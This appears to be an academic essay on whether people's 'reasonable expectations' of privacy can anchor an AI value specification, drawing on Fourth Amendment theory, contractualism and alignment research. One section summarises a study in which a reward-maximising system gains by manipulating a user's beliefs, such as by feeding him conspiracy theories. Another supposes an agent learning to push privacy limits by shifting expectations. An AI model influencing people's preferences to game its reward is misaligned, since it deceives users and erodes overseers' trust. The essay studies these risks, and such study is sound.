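Orin Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argues that when technology or social habits change, judges try to keep the balance of power between the police and the public roughly where it was. In his account, the Supreme Court tightens the rules when a change gives the police much more power and loosens them when it gives criminals an advantage.

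Cars show the theory working in favour of the police. A smuggler could drive away while an officer applied for a warrant, so in 1925 the Supreme Court allowed officers with good reason for suspicion to search a car without one. Thermal cameras and phone location records show the theory working against the police. They gave officers information about homes and past movements that was once impossible or very expensive to get, and the court responded by applying the Fourth Amendment to both.

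Kerr's theory reverses the drift model, in which more capable technology lowers expectations and so permits more. On his theory, more capable technology is the reason to permit less, because the old rules now give the police much more power. The *Chatrie* opinion reads like an application of this theory. Justice Kagan quoted *Kyllo* on preserving the degree of privacy that existed when the country adopted the Fourth Amendment, and quoted an earlier ruling on the duty to ensure that the progress of science does not erode it. *Kyllo* can support either view, because its aim is to preserve an old level of privacy but its "general public use" limit would let that level fall.

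Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* reports that Kerr's later book, *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, traces the approach back to the late nineteenth century and finds it among justices who otherwise disagree about how to read the Constitution. That range of support is some evidence that the theory describes how judges decide cases, but it also suggests that the theory leaves them considerable freedom. The votes in *Chatrie* support this. Justice Alito had favoured limits on long-term GPS tracking but dissented in *Chatrie*, which involved two hours of Google's records.

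Christopher Slobogin, who helped survey the public about police methods in 1993, doubts Kerr's theory both as a description and as an ideal. His *An Original Take on Originalism* (2011) argues that most of Kerr's examples support the theory poorly. He also considers it a form of originalism, the view that the Constitution's meaning was fixed when it was adopted, because Kerr measures every change against a hypothetical "Year Zero". A judge who restores the Year Zero balance assumes that it was a good one. Kerr's *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* restates the aim as restoring the earlier level of government power after a considerable change.

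The choice of year would matter a great deal for public information. In 1995, Hallam's neighbour would have had to visit the newspaper's office or a library and turn pages until he found the report. In 2015, he could have typed her name into a search engine and perhaps found it in a minute. Restoring the 1995 balance would mean refusing to tell him about the fine, while restoring the 2015 balance would mean treating the AI system much like a search engine. Nothing in the theory makes either year the right one, and the 2015 balance already includes an earlier loss of obscurity that people like Mario Costeja González went to court over.

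Kerr's balance also has only two sides, the government and the people it investigates, whereas an AI agent shifts power among many more parties. It helps a stranger profile Hallam, but it also helps a tenant investigate a landlord and a reporter find out how a minister paid for his house. Before such tools existed, the tedium of searching company registers in several countries helped protect the minister. Giving him back that protection would restore the old balance but make the world slightly worse. The theory is therefore most convincing where there are independent reasons to keep the old balance.

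### Predicting, accepting and being owed

People who claim that expectations have weakened may mean that the public now predicts more intrusion, that it minds intrusion less, or that it is no longer entitled to object. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

Expectations in the sense of predictions are the most likely to change as AI becomes more capable, and they should. If an AI agent can find a home address from an abbreviation in a family's posts, someone who thinks this is impossible is mistaken. Once she learns the truth, she will predict less privacy, and knowing this may help her because she can post less. But it would be odd if she lost a right by becoming better informed.

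Kugler and Strahilevitz's survey shows that people's predictions can differ from their views about entitlement. Some participants read about a person arrested for possessing cocaine, and others about a person arrested for attempted murder. The crime affected how much participants thought the person would expect a search, but not whether they thought police needed a warrant. The researchers suggest that some people took the first question to be about what officers would bother to do and the second about what officers may lawfully do. A survey that asked only one of these questions could have misled a judge.

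Acceptance is harder to observe because resignation looks so much like it. People who accept a practice think it is all right, or at least worth what they get in return, while people who are resigned to it still object but no longer think objecting will help. Neither group complains, and both keep using the service. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper reported a survey of about 1,500 Americans. More than half said they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and also said they had come to accept having little. A company that looked only at these people's behaviour might have concluded that they were happy to trade their data for discounts.

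In a 2023 Pew survey, about eight in ten Americans who had heard of AI likewise thought that companies would use it to handle personal information in ways people would not be comfortable with. A purely descriptive reading would count those uses as reasonable to expect, even though the participants predicted that people would dislike them. Justice Alito recognized this distinction in his 2012 opinion on GPS tracking, when he wrote that people who do not welcome a loss of privacy "may eventually reconcile themselves to this development as inevitable". He treated that as one way technology may change expectations, but did not say whether a court should give it the same weight as a willing change.

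One way to tell acceptance from resignation is to make refusal easy and see what people do. For years, apps tracked iPhone users across other companies' apps and websites. In 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission first, and many users refused once they could do so with a single tap. Their earlier silence had been poor evidence that they approved. Hallam has no such option for questions about her, so the fact that she has never complained to an AI company is almost no evidence of what she accepts.

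What people are owed can also change, but only for a reason other than the practice becoming common. For example, if publishing house prices helps buyers avoid paying too much, and sellers lose little by it, a seller has a weaker claim to keep the price secret than when nobody benefited from knowing it. That benefit would have been an equally good reason on the day the price register opened, when hardly anyone expected to be able to look prices up.

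More capable AI can also strengthen a person's claim. Printing that Daniel Osei swims on Thursdays put him at very little risk when only families at the school were likely to read it. Now that an agent can add that detail to a stranger's profile of him, his parents have more reason to object, even if they expect such agents to exist.

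## Can reasonable expectations serve as a stable value specification?

A developer could put its whole policy on people outside the conversation into one sentence: the model may use information about someone only in ways that person could reasonably expect. That sentence would be a value specification, a statement of what an AI system should aim at or respect, which the developer uses to train or judge it. Courts can live with a vague standard because they decide one case at a time and can correct each other. A specification has to guide millions of answers that no judge will ever see, so it should meet stricter conditions:

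- It gives definite answers, so that two careful people who apply it to the same request usually agree.
- It covers cases that nobody thought of when writing it.
- It stays put over time unless there is a good reason to change it.
- The system it governs cannot move it.
- The developer can justify it to the people it affects, including those who lose by it.

These conditions can conflict. A ban on mentioning any living person would give definite answers for decades, but no developer could justify it to a tenant who needs to find her landlord.

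### What people believe will happen

On the descriptive reading, a developer can at least check its answers. If a survey found that 70% of homeowners believe strangers look up sale prices, the developer would have evidence about whether looking up Ruth Hallam's house price fits reasonable expectations. This would not settle the matter, because the idea of an expectation doesn't set a threshold, whether 50% or 90%. But people could still agree on the survey result while disagreeing about the threshold.

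New cases are harder because few people have any belief about whether an agent can work out where a family lives from the cafés it visits. A language model could predict their survey answers, but they may have no opinion until someone asks. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research suggesting that people often form preferences on the spot, and that the wording and order of questions affect the result. Expectations about a technology that people first hear of in the survey are probably at least as easy to influence.

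The descriptive reading is the least stable. In the drift model, the developer's own products moved the standard that was meant to limit them. The developer would also struggle to justify the result to Hallam, who would have lost her protection only because profiling had become well known.

### What people are entitled to expect

On the normative reading, no product launch can reduce what Hallam is entitled to, because her entitlement never depended on what companies do. But it is hard to determine what she is entitled to. Consider the rule "an agent must not give out an address if the resident is entitled to expect privacy in it". If we change "entitled to expect privacy" to "entitled to privacy", the rule has the same result in every case. The word "expect" therefore adds nothing, and the developer needs an account of what people are owed before it can apply the rule.

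The developer can measure what people believe will happen, but those beliefs drift. What people are entitled to expect doesn't drift in the same way, but the developer can't work it out without first deciding what AI systems may do with public information, which is the question that expectations were supposed to answer.

Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms suggests a middle position. According to *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), she explains norms partly through two kinds of expectation. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one should do. A survey can measure both. Someone who is resigned to profiling may come to predict that her neighbour will look her up but still believe that most people on her street would disapprove, in which case her empirical expectation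 would have changed while her normative expectation stayed the same.

Norms may also be harder for one company to change. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines them through general patterns of sanctioning, meaning the ways people encourage or discourage behaviour. On this theory, newcomers tend to adopt existing norms, and only collective action can change them. But people can only sanction behaviour they know about. If Hallam's neighbour asks around about her past, someone may tell him to mind his own business, but nobody else hears what he asks an agent. A norm against prying could weaken simply because people no longer have occasion to enforce it.

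*Reading the Room* (2026) proposes that models follow a community's norms as they change, instead of fixed targets, but it also reports that language models strongly tended to imitate behaviour that no norm required. An agent with that tendency might see other agents compiling profiles and conclude that profiling is the norm. Even an agent that read the norms perfectly would only know what a community approves of. For example, a town may approve of landlords sharing a list of tenants who complain, even if those tenants have good reason to object.

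### Expectations that somebody created

In *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, the political philosopher Alexander Brown gives expectations a role that doesn't require a full theory of what people are owed. He asks when a government agency ought to do what people expect of it. Earlier accounts based the answer on the law behind an expectation, the justice of the institutions that produced it, or the legitimate authority of the government. Brown finds all three inadequate. An account based on law, for example, excludes a family that has built its life on disused land because custom had long allowed it. An account based on justice would leave people in an unjust society with hardly any legitimate expectations.

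On his own account, an expectation is legitimate if the agency was responsible for creating it while in charge of the matter. In one of his examples, Trafford Council in England had a policy against using its care payments to employ a relative from the same household. A woman asked whether she could employ her son, got no clear answer and went ahead. The council found out but did nothing for about a year, then gave her four weeks' notice. An ombudsman held that she and her son had a legitimate expectation that the arrangement was in order. By contrast, investors who had counted on the European Central Bank continuing to accept Greek bonds as collateral lost their case, because the bank had made only general statements and had denied having the power to control the outcome.

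Brown's theory avoids part of the dilemma. It holds that an agency that raises an expectation has an obligation because it caused that expectation. By a similar principle, Meta would have some obligation to protect Facebook and Instagram posts from scraping if its terms led the people who posted them to believe it would. An AI company that promises to withhold home addresses would likewise have a reason to keep that promise even after competitors had started giving the addresses out.

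Brown wrote the theory for government and thinks it might apply to private organisations that have a similar responsibility for decisions. He also denies that businesses ordinarily have a duty to correct expectations they merely allowed to form. A more basic problem with applying the theory to Hallam is that nobody led her to believe her fine would stay forgotten. She assumed it, and Brown excludes expectations that people form entirely by themselves.

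Under Brown's theory, an agency is also not responsible when people rely on something it has taken reasonable steps to warn them not to rely on. The government in Amsterdam's example, which announced every half hour that it was watching everyone, would therefore have frustrated no legitimate expectation. The theory can be used to hold a developer to its promises, but not to decide which promises it should make. Brown would also let agencies frustrate legitimate expectations for the public good if they pay adequate compensation. That is reasonable when the expectation concerns a grant, but money is a poor remedy for someone whose violent former partner has found her address.

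### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism could supply the missing account of what people are owed. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, a person may object to a principle because it burdens them, but must withdraw the objection if every alternative would burden someone else more. People object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints do not add up to outweigh a serious one.

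Suppose the principle is that agents give anyone's home address to anyone who asks. Hallam can object that a stranger might turn up at her door and that she might have to move. If agents decline instead, an honest neighbour can object only that he must knock on a few doors. Hallam's objection is stronger, and a thousand inconvenienced neighbours would not change that. The method also protects the one person in five who had needed to hide in the earlier example, where a 62% majority in favour of disclosure would have outvoted them. The minister who took a bribe would rather nobody checked the company register, but people who have to live under corrupt government have a much stronger objection to a rule that stops reporters from checking.

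Critics say this procedure is redundant, which Suikkanen lists in *Contractualism* among the main criticisms of the theory. If I can reject a principle because it permits wrong actions, I must already know which actions are wrong. "Entitled to expect" has nearly the same problem. Contractualists reply that "because it is wrong" is not a permissible objection. Objections must describe something that happens to an individual, such as danger or disrespect, and comparing those objections then determines what is wrong.

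That reply may defend Scanlon's theory, but it doesn't defend the standard of reasonable expectations. Hallam could not object that she was entitled to expect privacy, because the comparison is meant to establish that entitlement. Her actual expectations would still count in a smaller way, as evidence about burdens, alongside evidence about danger and embarrassment. If someone chose a house or a pseudonym because she believed it would make her hard to find, losing that protection harms her more than it harms someone who never relied on it.

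Contractualism also gives less definite answers when a harm is unlikely. A rule that lets agents help return lost parcels would make life slightly easier for thousands of people and might, very rarely, help a stalker. If we compare the eventual victim's burden with each user's convenience, the rule fails, but so would rules allowing telephone directories and most car journeys. If we discount the burden because it is improbable, we need to decide by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk among the theory's puzzle cases. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) formalizes the comparison. Each argument represents one individual's perspective and rests on principles that anyone in a similar situation could invoke. This could make an agent's reasoning easier to inspect, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each reason.

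### Preferences that an AI system can change

Alignment researchers have met the same difficulty with preferences. Developers often train an AI system to maximise a reward, a score for how much people like what it does, and assume that what people like is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the reward for an action depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change.

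In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob starts out hating them, so he rates the first exposure −100. That exposure turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. The total becomes positive at the third exposure, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at the time would influence him if it had at least three rounds, even though the original Bob would have wanted it never to start.

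The same could happen with privacy. Suppose a developer penalises an agent whenever it exceeds what people currently expect. The agent is penalised for its first few intrusive answers, but if those answers also make people expect intrusion, it is not penalised for later ones. Training might then lead the agent to keep pushing the limit, as the developer did in the drift model, without anyone at the company intending it.

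Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose evaluation should count when a person changes. Six of them have fairly close counterparts for expectations.

| Which evaluation counts | Counterpart for privacy | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person's at each moment | What people expect when the agent answers | The system can gain by changing expectations |
| The person's at the end | Whether people accept the practice afterwards | Earlier objections count for nothing |
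| The person's at the start | What people expected at a fixed date | It can lock in old attitudes |
| What it would have been without the system | What people would expect if the developer had done nothing | It gives up on improvements the system could bring |
| One that the designer chooses | The normative reading | The designer must know which one is right |
| Every state of mind the person could reach | Only uses that people would prefer to inaction, whatever they came to expect | It may permit nothing |

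They also considered making the system ignore the future, and forbidding it to alter how a person's preferences would naturally develop. A system that ignores the future may still learn to offer clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later. The ban on altering preferences often leaves the system with nothing it is allowed to do. All eight approaches either encouraged bad influence in some case or were too cautious to be practical.

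These examples are deliberately simple, and they prove only that each approach can fail, not how often. Bob's position also differs greatly from Hallam's. He uses the system and rates it, while she gives no feedback because she does not know about the conversation. Training an agent on its users' satisfaction would therefore leave out her distress. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to the combined preferences of a group, but combining preferences would again let a majority outvote people who have reason to hide.

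### Norms and agreements in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers should align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, rather than with preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. An assistant, for example, should help its user but avoid harming others. The authors still consider preferences useful as information about people's values.

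An example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues transfers easily to privacy. Most users might enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could have a veto because they could reasonably reject the majority's wish. Similarly, most users might enjoy an agent that profiles anyone they name, but the people profiled could have a veto over the inclusion of their addresses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that developers could ask the people most directly affected by a harm to judge it, since they often know more about it.

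The appeal to roles gives less definite answers than it may seem to. A good librarian would not compile a file on Hallam for a curious neighbour, but a good private investigator might. We would have to decide what kind of assistant an AI agent is before we could infer from its role what it may do, and much of the disagreement is about what kind of assistant it is.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that negotiations may fail, and answer that a system could follow the norms people would hypothetically agree to. They add that disagreement matters little when a system does little harm to outsiders, because each group can then use its own system. But a profile of Hallam can seriously harm an outsider. If her town cannot agree about such profiles, letting each resident choose an agent would amount to siding with the residents who want them.

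Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an agent approximate the agreement that everyone affected would reach, since it can't assemble them all before each answer. In ordinary cases, it would apply a rule that stands in for an earlier agreement. In unusual cases, it would simulate the bargain that the parties would strike. In new and important cases, real people might have to negotiate.

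They define the ideal bargain as the one that maximises the product Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ, where each Δu is how much one person gains compared with having no agreement. Gains of 5 and 1 give a product of 5, while gains of 3 and 3 give 9, so a more even split of the same total scores higher. The agent then chooses the method with the best expected result after a deduction for the resources it uses.

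Privacy fits this formula badly. Hallam gains nothing when a curious neighbour reads about her fine, so she would reject the bargain, which seems right. But the minister would reject a reporter's investigation for the same reason. Levine and colleagues note that Scanlon's test could replace mutual benefit, and this would remove the minister's veto. Bargaining over a general rule might also work, because even ministers gain something from living under honest government.

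The researchers gave four models 240 dilemmas that an agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it could not contact. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protected. Models told to follow rules did well on the other, easier half but much worse on these. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but produced the longest answers, and models that first chose between the two methods fell in between. However, the researchers wrote the dilemmas and defined the right answers by what such a negotiation would produce, which gave the negotiation method an advantage.

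This approach would help with Hallam's lost wallet. A rule against sharing her contact details would stop the finder from returning it, whereas a simulated Hallam would let the agent help him get a message to her. But the simulation is reliable only if the user's story is true, and a man who wants to find her for other reasons can say that he has her wallet.

### Four repairs and their costs

A developer could keep reasonable expectations in its specification but fix them at a date, so that its own products could no longer lower the standard. The date would be hard to choose because protection differed so much between 1995 and 2015, and people in either year had no view about agents that did not yet exist. A fixed date can also harm people who once wanted attention. A student who made everything public in 2015, hoping to be noticed, may want privacy now, and the old expectation would count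 against her.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled the danger of AI assistants relying on outdated values. In their model, the values best suited to society keep changing. In each round, people close a share *w* of the gap between their own values and those values, while a personal AI assistant pulls them back towards its record of what they used to value. Let α be the strength of that pull, λ the speed at which the assistant updates its record, and *v* the constant change in the best-suited values per round. Without random changes or the influence of other people, their equations imply that people's values eventually lag behind the best-suited values by (*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

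On a scale from −1 to 1, with *v* = 0.01 and *w* = α = 0.1, people with no assistant would trail by 0.1. With an assistant, they would trail by 0.2 if it updated at a rate of 0.1 and by 1.1 if it updated at a rate of 0.01. If the assistant never updated, the gap would keep growing.

The model gives a good reason to review any fixed standard, but only a weak reason to follow whatever society does. It scores people by how well their values suit current conditions, so someone who refused to accept cheap profiling would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not prescribing ethics, and that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

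The second repair is to ignore changes in expectations that the developer itself caused. This removes the developer's incentive to shift expectations and resembles the Cologne court's refusal to give weight to the AI industry's habits. But nobody can observe what people would have expected if a company had never existed. The repair also works poorly when each company applies it alone. If ten companies each lower people's expectations of privacy by 0.05, the total fall is 0.5. Each company ignores its own 0.05 and relies on the 0.45 that the others caused. Regulators could exclude all changes the industry caused, but they would have to separate its influence from that of phones, social media and the news.

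Some changes that a developer causes are also worth keeping, as when an accurate warning corrects someone's false belief. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, and argues that telling them apart requires knowing how a change came about. Kanwal and Tran propose that developers govern how AI influences preferences over time, so that changes rest on good information, involve no manipulation, and have people's approval on reflection. These conditions are sensible, but applying them takes normative judgement, which the descriptive reading was supposed to avoid.

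Under the third repair, the standard would change only after public deliberation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that the acceptable uses of AI need continual re-examination, perhaps through regular votes or other forms of participation whose results developers translate into new model behaviour. A citizens' assembly, in which a representative sample of the public discusses an issue and recommends a policy, could hear from a tenant, a reporter and a woman in hiding before reaching a view about addresses. A standard set this way would be much easier to justify than one set by a survey or a company's private decision. But the process would be slow and expensive, and the assembly could not discuss every new kind of inference. Whoever wrote its briefing papers would have some power over the result, and a majority could still vote to expose a minority.

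That last risk is a reason for the fourth repair, a few firm rules that expectations cannot override. An agent might refuse to look up a private person's home address, compile a profile of a child for a stranger, or name the person behind a pseudonym. Such rules are definite, would not change with public opinion, and are easier to explain to Daniel Osei's parents than a calculation about what people currently expect.

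Firm rules get in the way of people with good reasons to break them. The address rule, for example, hinders a tenant with a leaking ceiling. The rule on pseudonyms would protect a minister who praises himself from an anonymous account, as well as a person who writes about living with bipolar disorder. A parent who wants to know what strangers could find out about her child asks for almost the same profile as a stranger would, and the agent cannot easily tell them apart. The developer could allow exceptions where someone reliable has checked the user's identity, but each exception makes the rule less definite. Firm rules also don't cover Hallam's fine, which doesn't involve an address, a child or a pseudonym.

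### The neighbour's requests under rival standards

A developer could also replace expectations with consent, harm or contextual integrity. The table applies each of these standards to the three requests about Hallam (for her work email, her home address and everything the agent can find). It assumes that she agreed to appear on her firm's staff page and that the neighbour gave no particular reason for asking.

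| Standard | Work email | Home address | "Everything" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive expectations | Yes | No at first, but yes once people expect agents to give out addresses | The same |
| Consent | Yes | No | No |
| Harm | Yes | No, because the possible harm is grave | Unclear, because most of the facts are harmless |
| Contextual integrity | Yes, because the firm published it for outsiders | Probably no, because the register exists for property dealings | No, unless something justifies the new flow |

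Requiring consent gives the most definite answers and is easy to justify to Hallam. It is much harder to justify to everyone else, because it would let the minister veto an investigation. Companies can also manipulate consent. A platform that hides permission for AI profiling in its terms would soon have agreement from millions of people who never read them.

Harm is a more stable standard, because a stalker is no less dangerous when people expect agents to reveal addresses. It also permits the reporter's work, provided the developer counts the harm that corruption does. But harm is difficult to predict from one conversation, and it doesn't cover everything people object to about profiles. If the neighbour reads twelve pages about Hallam, tells nobody and never acts on them, any harm is hard to identify, yet many people in Hallam's place would feel wronged.

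Contextual integrity explains that complaint best, because the information has left the settings it came from. It covers new cases well and allows the reporter to use the company register. But part of the dilemma remains, because the norms in its first stage can drift and people disagree about the judgements in its second.

The standards differ more if the neighbour says that Hallam has offered to drive his children to school and asks whether she has ever been fined for a driving offence. The consent standard would still forbid an answer, but the harm standard would favour one because the children's safety matters more than her embarrassment, and contextual integrity would probably allow one too. A survey of expectations could support answering or refusing, depending on whether it mentioned the children.
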